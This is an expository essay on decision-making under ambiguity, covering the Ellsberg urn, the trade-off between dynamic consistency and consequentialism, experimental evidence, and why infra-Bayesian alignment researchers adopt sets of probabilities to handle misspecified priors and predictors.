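This second argument is weaker than it looks. Consider a Bayesian who assigns probabilities to the possible mixtures and is initially indifferent between black and red. After hearing "not yellow", the Bayesian expects more red balls in the urn but still assigns black and red a probability of one half each. These probabilities already account for the evidence. Preferring red requires a further step, such as discarding the mixtures that made the announcement less likely.

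### Why one property has to go

No consequentialist updating rule can prevent this change of plans. After learning "not yellow", the agent faces the same two bets in both versions of the game, which differ only in what they pay on yellow. A consequentialist agent must therefore rank the bets the same way in both versions, but its plans require opposite rankings.

The agent could still try to satisfy both plans by becoming indifferent between black and red, say by giving each a probability of one half. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which gives a utility of 19/36 if the ball is black or red and leaves the payoff on yellow unchanged. The option is not good enough to change either plan. After "not yellow", however, it gives 19/36 for certain, which the indifferent agent prefers to an even chance of a utility of 1. The agent would need the probability of black to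 be at least 19/36 to stick to black in one version, and the same for red to stick to red in the other, so no single credal set can support both plans.

The general argument needs no credal sets. Take any event *E* and any two acts that have the same outcomes outside *E*.

1. By dynamic consistency, the agent's ranking of the two acts after learning *E* matches its ranking beforehand.
2. By consequentialism, its ranking after learning *E* does not depend on what the acts would have paid outside *E*.
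3. So its ranking beforehand cannot depend on that shared payoff either.

Line 3 is Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's choices violate. Anyone who makes those choices must give up dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both. The argument assumes that the agent judges a plan only by its outcome in each state and does not care when uncertainty is resolved. Siniscalchi notes that this is a substantive assumption about preferences.

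Siniscalchi describes the result as a folk theorem, which specialists knew in several versions. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, kept Savage's other postulates but replaced the sure-thing principle with a stricter form of dynamic consistency than Hanany and Klibanoff's. They showed that the agent must then bet as if it had a single probability distribution, which Ellsberg's typical chooser does not do. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved the link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayes' rule from weaker and more intuitive axioms.

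Hill (2018) reports in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that critics have used problems of this kind to criticise the whole literature on ambiguity. Siniscalchi instead sees an ordinary trade-off. A theorist can have any two of dynamic consistency, consequentialism and complete freedom in which attitudes to ambiguity a model allows, and economists have tried giving up each of them. The infra-Bayesian update gives up consequentialism by letting the choice between black and red depend on the off-branch payoff, which is what the agent would have received in the cases its observation ruled out.

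### Information that widens the range

In the urn example, the agent changes its mind only if it learns that the ball is not yellow. In dilation, the agent's beliefs become less precise whatever it learns.

Take a fair coin and an unrelated event whose probability *q* is unknown. Someone tosses the coin out of sight, checks whether the event has happened, and tells the agent whether the two "agree". They agree if the coin landed heads and the event happened, or if it landed tails and the event did not happen. The probability of agreement is

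½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½,

whatever *q* is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is then ½*q* / ½ = *q* if the agent hears "agree", and 1 − *q* if it hears "disagree". Suppose that *q* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent began with a probability of exactly one half for heads, and after either answer it has the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. The two ranges are the same only because this one is symmetric around one half. If *q* lay between 0.2 and 0.6, "agree" would give 0.2 to 0.6 and "disagree" would give 0.4 to 0.8.

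Suppose again that utility is proportional to money. With *q* between 0.1 and 0.9, a maxmin agent values a $10 bet on heads at $5 before it hears the answer and at $1 afterwards. Beforehand, it plans to turn down an offer of $4 for the bet, but it accepts once it hears the answer. Anyone who knows its credal set can predict this without knowing what the answer will be. Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't change this, because the probability of each answer is the same for every value of *q*, so the agent discards none of them.

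For any fixed *q*, the probability of heads after the answer averages one half. If *q* is 0.7, for example, the probability moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chances. This average no longer holds for the maxmin agent because it picks a different worst case after each answer. It assumes that *q* is 0.1 after "agree" and 0.9 after "disagree". When it judged the whole plan in advance, it had to use a single *q* for both answers. The worst case also changes in the urn example. For a bet on red after "not yellow", the worst case is that the urn has few red balls, but few red balls did no harm to the whole plan, which included a prize on yellow.

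### Which property people give up

Dominiak and colleagues tested the urn with an announcement in an experiment in Mannheim. Their urn held 30 balls, of which 10 were yellow and the other 20 were blue or green in unknown proportions. Participants made the two standard Ellsberg choices, then said what they would choose if they learned that the drawn ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4. The experimenters excluded six people who had no confidence in at least one of their choices. Of the remaining 84 participants, 46 were ambiguity averse.

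Of those 46, 35 satisfied consequentialism but not dynamic consistency, six did the reverse, and five satisfied neither. The design somewhat favoured consequentialism, since random answers would have satisfied it half the time and dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. Even so, participants who were not neutral to ambiguity satisfied consequentialism much more often than chance (79%) and dynamic consistency less often than chance (12%). Among the 35, 83% chose as full Bayesian updating predicts and 17% as maximum likelihood predicts.

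Those participants only imagined the announcement. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 people real information. A bag held 100 odd-numbered cards and 100 even-numbered cards. Each set had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in the same unknown mixture. Participants picked one colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even. Choosing blue for one and yellow for the other gave exactly 67 winning cards out of 200, whatever the mixture, while choosing red for both gave 66. The experimenters then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even, so the chance of winning with blue or yellow now depended on the unknown mixture, and let participants choose again.

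Among the 51 ambiguity-averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 who had chosen a hedge. After the announcement, 17 of them switched to red, as consequentialism predicts for an ambiguity-averse person, and four kept to their plan. Most of the ambiguity-averse participants who seemed to satisfy both properties had chosen red for both from the start, giving up one winning card in 200. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect they had not worked out the hedge. If their choices do not count as dynamically consistent, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse group qualifies.

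Participants in that experiment did not know that they would get a second choice, so the results cannot show whether people foresee their own changes of mind. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020) was designed to measure this. The study used a transparent machine that blew four blue, six red and ten yellow balls around too fast to count. In each of 60 problems, 58 participants divided tokens among the three colours, learned one colour that the drawn ball was not, lost the tokens on that colour, and could then redivide the rest.

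Georgalos fitted four models to each person's choices. One was expected utility with Bayes' rule. The other three used the rule that weighs the worst and best cases in a credal set, and differed in how people plan. A resolute person sticks to the original division. A naive person chooses the best division at each stage without expecting to change it. A sophisticated person predicts the later change and allows for it from the start.

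| Type | Participants, 1% significance level | Participants, 5% significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28 (48%) | 23 (40%) |
| Sophisticated | 18 (31%) | 20 (34%) |
| Naive | 9 (16%) | 12 (21%) |
| Resolute | 3 (5%) | 3 (5%) |

By the stricter test, only three of the 30 people who departed from expected utility were resolute. The division between the other types is less certain. When Georgalos added a fifth type, an expected utility maximiser whose attitude to risk changes between the stages, it fitted 17% of participants best, and the sophisticated share fell to 24%. Some apparent responses to ambiguity may therefore be changes in people's attitude to risk.

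A newer experiment, *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, also had people divide money in two stages and sorted them into the same four types, but it compared a group paid according to its choices with one that was not. Naive behaviour, which it calls myopic, was slightly more common without payment. It reports that a significant proportion of participants were dynamically consistent, which seems to contradict Georgalos. Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies define consistency. Georgalos counts sophisticated people as violating dynamic consistency, because their preferences change when the information arrives. The newer study counts them as consistent, because they only make plans they will later be willing to carry out.

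## What have economists given up to restore consistent plans?

Economists have developed a theory for each way of resolving Siniscalchi's trade-off. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the credal sets an agent may hold, which preserves both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Siniscalchi lets preferences change and has the agent plan around the change. Hanany and Klibanoff let updated beliefs depend on the original plan, which violates consequentialism.

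The urn with an announcement shows what each theory gives up. The hard case is the version in which a yellow ball pays $10. An agent that uses full Bayesian updating first plans to bet on red, which is worth 2/3, but then switches to black, which it originally valued at only 7/12.

### Rectangular credal sets

Unlike an expected utility, a maxmin value usually doesn't split into one part for each possible announcement, because a single distribution has to be the worst case for the whole plan. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) gives the condition under which a maxmin value does split this way.

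Suppose the agent will learn whether event *E* has happened. Its credal set *C* is rectangular if, for any distributions *P*, *Q* and *R* in *C*, the set also contains the distribution that gives each event *A* the probability

P(*E*) Q(*A* | *E*) + P(not *E*) R(*A* | not *E*).

In other words, the agent can take its view of the announcement from one distribution and its later views from others, and the combination is still in *C*. The value of an act then splits:

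V(*f*) = min over *P* ∈ *C* of [P(*E*) V(*f* | *E*) + P(not *E*) V(*f* | not *E*)],

where V(*f* | *E*) is the lowest expected utility of *f* after full Bayesian updating on *E*. An act that looks better after either announcement therefore looks better beforehand too. Epstein and Schneider prove a converse as well. If an agent follows the maxmin rule at every stage of a fixed schedule of announcements, it is dynamically consistent only if its credal set is rectangular for that schedule and it uses full Bayesian updating.

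The set *C* for the 120-ball urn is not rectangular when the announcement is about yellow. The smallest rectangular set that contains it comes from the following steps:

1. The probability of "not yellow" is 1/3 + *a*, which runs from 7/12 to 3/4.
2. After "not yellow", the probability of black runs from 4/9 to 4/7.
3. In *C*, these two numbers move together. With 30 red balls they are 7/12 and 4/7, and with 50 red balls they are 3/4 and 4/9. The rectangular set allows every pairing.
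4. The probability of black is the product of the two, so it now runs from 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27 to 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7.

The agent knows that the urn holds 40 black balls, but it now chooses as if there could be anywhere from about 31 to 51. The low figure comes from multiplying the chance of "not yellow" in an urn with 30 red balls by the chance of black given "not yellow" in an urn with 50 red balls. No urn that the agent considers possible has both of these chances.

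| Bet | Maxmin value with *C* | Maxmin value with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 7/27 (about 0.26) |
| Red | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Black or yellow | 7/12 (about 0.58) | 7/12 (about 0.58) |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 4/7 (about 0.57) |

The agent still prefers betting on black to betting on red, but it now prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, so the Ellsberg pattern is gone. Because the agent never plans to bet on red, it never changes its mind about doing so.

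Whether *C* is rectangular also depends on what the agent learns and when. If the agent instead learns whether the ball is black, *C* is already rectangular, because every distribution in it gives black the same probability. The agent then keeps both Ellsberg choices. So its ranking of black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow can depend on what it will learn before the payout, even though that information changes no payoff.

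Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic for Ellsberg's urn. They defend it for settings where people naturally form beliefs one step at a time, as in much of macroeconomics and finance. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one each period, and the agent knows only a range for the chance that it goes up. Any choice of these one-step ranges determines exactly one rectangular set.

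A rectangular set can still leave out information that the agent has. Suppose the agent knows that the chance of a rise is the same every period and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of a rise followed by a fall is then between 0.24 and 0.25. A rectangular set lets the chance differ between periods, which widens that range to between 0.16 and 0.36. The agent's choices then no longer reflect its knowledge that the chance is constant.

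Epstein and Schneider reply that the set of distributions an agent considers possible can differ from the set it uses to choose. The second set also reflects the agent's reasoning about later choices, so enlarging it doesn't imply a false belief about the world. This describes the mathematics fairly, but it doesn't make the urn choice more attractive, since the agent still gives up a bet it knows has a 2/3 chance of winning for one whose chance might be only 7/12.

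Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to the restriction. They think a theory of rational choice ought to cover how an agent should use any information it has, and hearing that a ball isn't yellow is ordinary information. A modeller who rules out awkward combinations of beliefs and announcements avoids that question.

Other models of ambiguity need similar restrictions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) characterises when the smooth model can have both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, and the condition resembles rectangularity. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) studies agents that choose how much to consume over time and calculate the value of a plan recursively, one period at a time. Under a standard monotonicity assumption, these agents must have constant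 absolute ambiguity aversion, meaning that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change how cautious they are. This excludes agents that worry less about ambiguity as they become better off. Robust decision processes model worst-case planning in a changing environment, and use a version of rectangularity to keep the planning tractable.

### Planning around the change

An agent can also keep its credal set, accept that its preferences will change, and plan accordingly. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, develops this approach from work by the economist Robert Strotz, who studied people whose tastes change over time. A sophisticated planner first works out what it will choose after each announcement. It then discards any plan it won't carry out and picks the best of the rest according to its current preferences.

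Suppose the agent can bet immediately or wait for the announcement for free. If yellow pays $10, betting on red immediately is worth 2/3. The agent knows that if it waits, it will bet on black after hearing "not yellow", so waiting is worth only 7/12. It therefore bets immediately, and would give up to 1/12 in utility to avoid hearing the announcement, or about 83 cents if utility is proportional to money. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black and will still want to after the announcement, so hearing it does no harm.

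The coin whose toss may or may not "agree" with an unrelated event gives a starker example. The agent now values its $10 bet on heads at $5, but it foresees that learning whether the toss agreed with the event will make it sell the bet for $4, whatever the answer. It would therefore pay up to $1 to avoid finding out.

An expected utility maximiser never pays to avoid information in this way, and Galanis (2021) counts the positive value of information among that theory's attractions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call the behaviour information aversion and consider it irrational. They argue that a statistician who chose to ignore some of the available data should be embarrassed. They find the result especially odd because economists introduced ambiguity to describe a lack of reliable information, which ought to make new information more welcome.

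Siniscalchi replies that the agent is paying for commitment. If the agent waits, it learns something, but its later preferences also take over the choice. To test whether it dislikes information itself, we would have to let it commit to a plan in advance and then offer the announcement. An agent that can commit to any plan is never worse off for listening, because it can choose a plan that ignores what it hears.

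On the urn, an agent that can commit gains nothing from the announcement either, because it gets the same two bets whether it listens or not. The whole 1/12 is therefore the value of commitment. Siniscalchi changes the problem so that the information is useful. If we translate his change to the 120-ball urn, an agent that bets immediately can choose only between black-or-yellow and red. If it waits, it can bet on yellow when the ball is yellow, and on black or red when it isn't.

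With commitment, the agent would wait, bet on yellow if it could and otherwise bet on red. This plan wins on red or yellow and is worth 2/3, whereas the best immediate bet is worth 7/12, so the information is worth 1/12. Without commitment, the agent knows that it will choose black after "not yellow". Waiting is then worth 7/12, the same as betting immediately, so the agent doesn't mind whether it hears the announcement.

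People accept a loss to commit themselves in other situations, for example when a smoker throws away a packet of cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison because a craving has a physical cause that the smoker can't argue away, whereas a credal set and an updating rule are parts of a model that the agent made up and can revise. Siniscalchi answers that once an agent has decided to keep its inconsistent preferences, criticising how it copes with them only repeats that they are inconsistent.

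Siniscalchi shows that an observer can detect sophistication from an agent's initial choices among whole decision problems, so it isn't necessary to describe a sophisticated planner as a series of selves playing a game against one another, as economists often do. In the urn example, the agent would prefer a problem that offers only the bet on red after the announcement to one that offers both red and black. It would be indifferent between having both bets and having only black. This pattern shows that the agent expects to choose black and wishes it wouldn't. The analysis works for any updating rule and any attitude to ambiguity, so of the three properties in the trade-off, the agent gives up only dynamic consistency.

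### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff make the agent carry out its original plan by changing which distributions it updates. Their rules use the event *E*, the chosen act *g* and the menu of acts that were available. The rule that keeps as much ambiguity as possible works as follows:

1. Find every distribution in *C* under which *g* has at least as high an expected utility as any other act on the menu with the same outcomes outside *E*.
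2. Apply Bayes' rule to those distributions, and note the lowest expected utility that any of them then gives *g*.
3. Keep every distribution in *C* that gives *g* at least that much after Bayes' rule, and discard the rest.

If yellow pays nothing, the plan is to bet on black. The distributions that support this plan have no more red balls than black ones, so the agent keeps only those with 30 to 40 red balls. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst-case probability is 1/2 for black and 3/7 for red, so it bets on black as planned. If yellow pays $10, the plan is to bet on red, and the agent keeps the distributions with 40 to 50 red balls. The worst-case probability is then 1/2 for red and 4/9 for black, so it bets on red as planned.

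The two sets share only the distribution with exactly 40 red balls. If the menu also includes the earlier third option, which gives a certain 19/36 after "not yellow", the sets have no distribution in common.

| Payoff on yellow | Menu | Plan | Red balls in the distributions kept | P(black) after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Two bets | Black | 30 to 40 | 1/2 to 4/7 |
| $10 | Two bets | Red | 40 to 50 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
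| $0 | Third option added | Black | 30 to about 36 | 19/36 to 4/7 |
| $10 | Third option added | Red | About 45 to 50 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

The agent never takes the third option, but its presence on the menu changes what the agent believes about the urn after the announcement. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every dynamically consistent rule for updating credal sets depends on the menu. This dependence can be limited to options that no other available option beats on *E*, and some of these rules do not depend on which of several equally good plans the agent chose.

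The rules keep the chosen plan optimal, but they can't preserve the agent's whole ranking of acts. Suppose an act pays $10 on yellow in the urn example. The worst case is the fewest possible red balls if the act pays more than $10 on red, and the most possible if it pays less. After the agent learns "not yellow", the worst case over a credal set on black and red depends only on whether the act pays more on red than on black, so the comparison with yellow is lost. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 rule, which the infra-Bayesian update resembles, keeps that comparison by evaluating each act together with a fixed payoff outside *E*.

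When the credal set is rectangular for the announcement, Hanany and Klibanoff's ambiguity-maximising rule is the same as full Bayesian updating. The rule therefore agrees with Epstein and Schneider's theory where that theory applies, and it also covers announcements for which the set is not rectangular.

Hansen and Sargent's robust control model also keeps one plan consistent. As Epstein and Schneider describe it, the agent finds the worst-case distribution for its plan and measures how far that distribution is from the reference model, given what it has since learned. It then considers only distributions that are no further from the reference model. Comparisons with the planned act remain consistent, but comparisons between other acts may not.

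Siniscalchi's main objection is that ambiguity should depend on information. Suppose an urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are black and at most 30 are red. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on black and keeps its whole credal set after hearing "not yellow". If yellow pays and the agent plans to bet on red, it keeps only the distribution with 30 balls of each colour, so it no longer perceives any ambiguity. The agent has the same information about the urn in both cases. The payoff on yellow doesn't count as extra information, because the agent was never uncertain about it.

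Someone could accept that past possibilities affect what people want without accepting that they affect beliefs. Siniscalchi points out that a person who departs from expected utility but still bets according to a single probability distribution can violate consequentialism without changing their judgements of likelihood. Violating consequentialism distorts beliefs only under ambiguity.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein make the same charge of distortion and add that the rules let sunk costs influence later choices. Their practical objection is that an agent must find its best complete plan before it can use one of these rules, which then has it follow that plan. A Bayesian can wait and calculate only for the announcement that occurs, which may be exponentially easier if there are many possible announcements. Hanany and Klibanoff see the rules partly as an account of resolute choice, the philosopher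 Edward McClennen's term for sticking to a plan that one's later preferences might oppose. The rules give the agent later preferences that support the plan.

### What the agent expects to learn

Hill argues that the three-way conflict depends on the usual assumption that the agent expects to hear only "yellow" or "not yellow". The assumption matters because dynamic consistency concerns plans, and people plan for the possibilities they have in mind.

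If the agent also thinks it may hear nothing, then when yellow pays $10 it might prefer black after hearing "not yellow" and red after hearing nothing. Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires an initial preference for one option only if that option is at least as good in every situation the agent envisages, and better in some. Black and red are each preferred in one situation, so the agent can initially prefer red without being inconsistent. In a worked example with the same structure as the urn, Hill sets the probability of hearing nothing at 2/3. The agent then makes both Ellsberg choices and satisfies consequentialism and this form of dynamic consistency.

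Hill proves that if an agent knows exactly which announcements are possible, dynamic consistency requires a rectangular credal set. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences must therefore either be dynamically inconsistent or expect a different set of announcements from the one in the model. Hill takes this as a new defence of rectangularity. An economist who models an agent with a non-rectangular set should first check whether the announcements in the model are the ones the agent expects.

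This is useful advice for modelling people, whose expectations an observer may easily get wrong. It doesn't help much with Hanany and Klibanoff's problem if the agent knows that someone will tell it whether the ball is yellow. The agent must then hold a rectangular set, and the smallest such set containing *C* makes it choose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow.

Hill also reconsiders why an agent might refuse free information. Accepting information changes what the agent expects to learn, so it may also change the agent's credal set before the information arrives. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent never has a reason to refuse information, whatever the menu, if and only if its credal set after accepting would lie inside its credal set after refusing. On this account, an agent refuses information only if accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to get.

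For example, suppose an agent already expects to learn whether the ball is black and is offered the chance to learn whether it is yellow. The agent has no reason to refuse if it would get both answers, because it would then know the exact colour. It may refuse if the second answer would replace the first.

The result is less comforting for an agent that holds *C* and would get no information if it refused the announcement. To satisfy Hill's condition, the agent needs a rectangular set that lies inside *C*. Every distribution in *C* gives black a probability of 1/3, so every pairing of a chance of "not yellow" with a later chance of black must multiply to 1/3. That is possible only if the set contains a single distribution, so the agent would have to stop being ambiguity averse about the urn as soon as it agreed to listen. If it adopted the smallest rectangular set containing *C* instead,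 its best plan after accepting would be worth 7/12, compared with 2/3 after refusing. It would therefore turn down the announcement when yellow pays $10, just as the sophisticated planner does, even though accepting would not make it lose any other information.

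## Why did alignment researchers turn to sets of probabilities?

Alignment researchers turned to sets of probabilities because the real world is more complex than any agent in it, so an agent cannot have a complete description of the world among its hypotheses. A set of probability distributions lets the agent describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A person facing Ellsberg's urn has a different problem, since they know everything that could happen and lack only the odds.

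### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which spreads probability over a class of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of the environment. Realizability is the assumption that one of these hypotheses is true. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis positive probability. As Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the predictions of a learner with such a prior eventually match what it observes. If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, it is misspecified and this guarantee no longer holds.

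Gelb illustrates misspecification with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that all flips of a coin have the same unknown bias and that every bias is equally likely at the start. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is then

(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose that the flips actually come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

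| Run just finished | Heads so far | Flips so far | Predicted chance of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 2/5 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 6/17 (about 0.35) | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 2/3 | 32 tails |

At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the result that never occurs in the next run. It then needs about a third of that run to return to even odds, so its mistakes last longer as the runs grow. More data doesn't help, because the share of heads never converges. Misspecification is not always this harmful. If heads and tails alternated, the learner's prediction would approach one half, which misses the pattern but is the best prediction any fixed bias can give.

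A richer prior would solve the coin problem, since a very short program can generate the doubling runs. The case against realizability is that no usable prior is rich enough for the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large. The agent is also part of the world it is trying to describe. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Kosoy explained why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. It has to work with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them, and it could always hear a prediction of its own behaviour and do the opposite. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. For the same reason, an agent cannot perfectly model someone who can predict it, because that model would contain a perfect model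 of the agent.

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game learn to predict one another if their priors give some probability to what the others do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines the grain of truth problem as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who believe the others are using that class. Suppose two players each believe that the other uses a strategy a computer can run within a minute. Working out the best reply to all such strategies may take longer than a minute, and then both beliefs are false.

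Researchers disagree about whether anyone has solved this problem. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a class built with a reflective oracle has the required property. Such an oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle, and it randomises when a definite answer would create a contradiction. Kosoy and Pathak still consider finding a general and natural class an open problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). On AXRP, Kosoy had objected that the players must agree in advance on the same oracle and the same type of prior. The proof is still valid, but this requirement limits its use for an agent that meets others with which it has no such agreement.

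Learning theory has an older response to misspecification, called agnostic learning. The learner assumes nothing about the environment and aims only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, this usually takes far too much data in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards how to act.

A commenter under Gelb's post questions whether irreflexivity matters for learning. Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about how networks are labeled. Under the first, the label is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. Under the second, it is the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both numbers are extremely hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can ask for the label of a network in which every point is linked to every other. If the label is the number of points, the first hypothesis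 is true, and if it is 1, the second is. The learner has then identified a hypothesis that it could never simulate. Someone replied that the point is correct but such cases are contrived, and that it would be very surprising if anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right, but the argument then rests mainly on the complexity of the world rather than on self-reference.

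### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy's solution was to allow hypotheses that describe only part of what happens. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) considers a stream of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The repeats are easy to predict, but the other bits could follow any pattern, including one that no computer could generate. An incomplete model of the stream is the convex set of all distributions under which the repetition is certain. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every true model on the list.

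Kosoy argues on AXRP against averaging the distributions in the set and carrying on as a Bayesian, because the average is itself a single distribution and so makes definite predictions about the unpredictable bits too. An agent can only use distributions simple enough for it to compute, so a Bayesian agent is certain that the entire world is that simple, which Kosoy calls a dogmatic belief.

A recent result weakens this objection. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian method whose hypotheses include every computable process. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that its standard form can fail to learn even the repeated-bit rule if someone chooses the free bits based on its predictions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a single Bayesian predictor with a reflective oracle does learn this rule, as well as any computable rule that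 keeps the probability of the next bit within a given range.

The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. The hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total error can exceed the hybrid's by only a limited amount. If the predictor kept breaking the rule, the difference would exceed that limit.

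Learning a partial regularity therefore doesn't always require sets of probabilities as hypotheses. But no real computer has a reflective oracle, and Kusum's result is about prediction rather than action. An agent that has to bet on one of the free bits would still rely on a definite probability that may be badly wrong.

Infra-Bayesianism uses the maxmin rule for such decisions, mainly because the agent can then expect at least the value that the rule assigns to its plan, provided the true environment belongs to the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead derived the rule from axioms about preferences.

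*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis (Kosoy, 2024), gives an example that combines learning with caution. An algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Each hypothesis fixes the average total and allows any division. The algorithm can learn the total, but it has to plan for the worst division. The red and yellow balls in the 120-ball urn also have a fixed total and an unknown division.

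### Betting against a predictor

Gelb also argues against Bayesianism with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of true answers are equally likely. A predictor called Omega knows the answers, foresees how its opponent would reply to each question, and chooses which question to ask. The opponent may refuse to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

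Bob is a Bayesian who makes the usual causal assumption that his reply doesn't affect the true answer. Whichever question he hears, he must assign either yes or no a probability of at least one half. He therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $1.10 − ½ × $1 = $0.05 by giving the more likely answer, so he bets. Suspecting Omega isn't enough to protect him, because if he thinks that Omega asks A mainly when the answer is no, he says no, and Omega has foreseen that too.

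Suppose Bob would say yes to both questions.

| True answer to A | True answer to B | Probability | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | B | −$1 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | A | −$1 |
| No | No | 1/4 | Either | −$1 |

Bob's true expectation is 1.10/4 − 3/4 = −$0.475 per round. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, a series of bets that look acceptable but guarantee a loss. But Bob wins a quarter of the rounds, so an overall loss is only nearly certain, even over many rounds.

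Ingrid follows the maxmin rule, and her credal set has a distribution for every way Omega's choice of question could depend on the true answers. Any plan that involves betting loses on average under at least one of these distributions. Refusing is worth zero, so she refuses. Her beliefs dilate, as they did with the coin and the unrelated event. Before Omega speaks, she gives yes a probability of one half on each question, and afterwards the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

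Ingrid's refusal depends on the assumption that Omega may be able to predict any coin she tosses. If she had a coin that Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and she could expect to gain five cents a round. Betting by coin toss would then be her best plan under the maxmin rule. As Kosoy notes in the thesis, a random choice can be strictly better than any fixed choice when beliefs are credal sets, which never happens with a single prior. Bob could also toss the coin, but he has no reason to, because he never expects it to do better than the answer he considers likelier. Infra-Bayesian theory usually allows for Omega predicting the coin because it treats a random number generator as part of the environment.

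A Bayesian can also avoid the losing bet without a coin. If Bob adopts the hypothesis that Omega's question depends on what he plans to answer, he will calculate that betting is worth −$0.475 and refuse. Gelb says that Bob must then drop the causal assumption and accept an odd causal structure. But the structure needn't be odd, since Omega chooses the question by predicting Bob, and Bob's plan can influence the question without influencing the true answers.

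However, Bob has to evaluate whole plans before he hears the question. If he waits and treats the true answer as already fixed, he can't settle on a reply, because whichever answer he expects to give is probably wrong, which is a reason to switch. He also needs a suitable hypothesis in his prior. "I am wrong three times out of four" is enough, so he doesn't have to simulate Omega, and a few dozen losing rounds would make that hypothesis very likely. But a different Omega might let him win for a year and then exploit him. Bob would need a hypothesis for every such strategy, whereas Ingrid's set covers all of them. The drawback of her approach is that she also refuses to bet if Omega picks its questions at random, when betting would earn five cents a round.

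The game is therefore a good argument against Bayesians who leave predictors out of their models, but it doesn't refute Bayesianism in general. The stronger argument is still that an agent cannot list every way a more powerful opponent might behave.

### What they borrowed and what they rediscovered

Kosoy used economists' vocabulary early on. The 2017 paper describes an incomplete model as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. In one example, a sensor gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time, so each of the three possible readings always has a probability of at least 0.1. This is ε-contamination of the uniform distribution, with ε = 0.7.

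Kosoy's paper takes its methods from computer science. It adapts logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power, and treats forecasts as prices in a prediction market where no gambler can make unlimited profits. The forecaster's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, but its forecast is a single distribution, so it doesn't need a worst-case rule.

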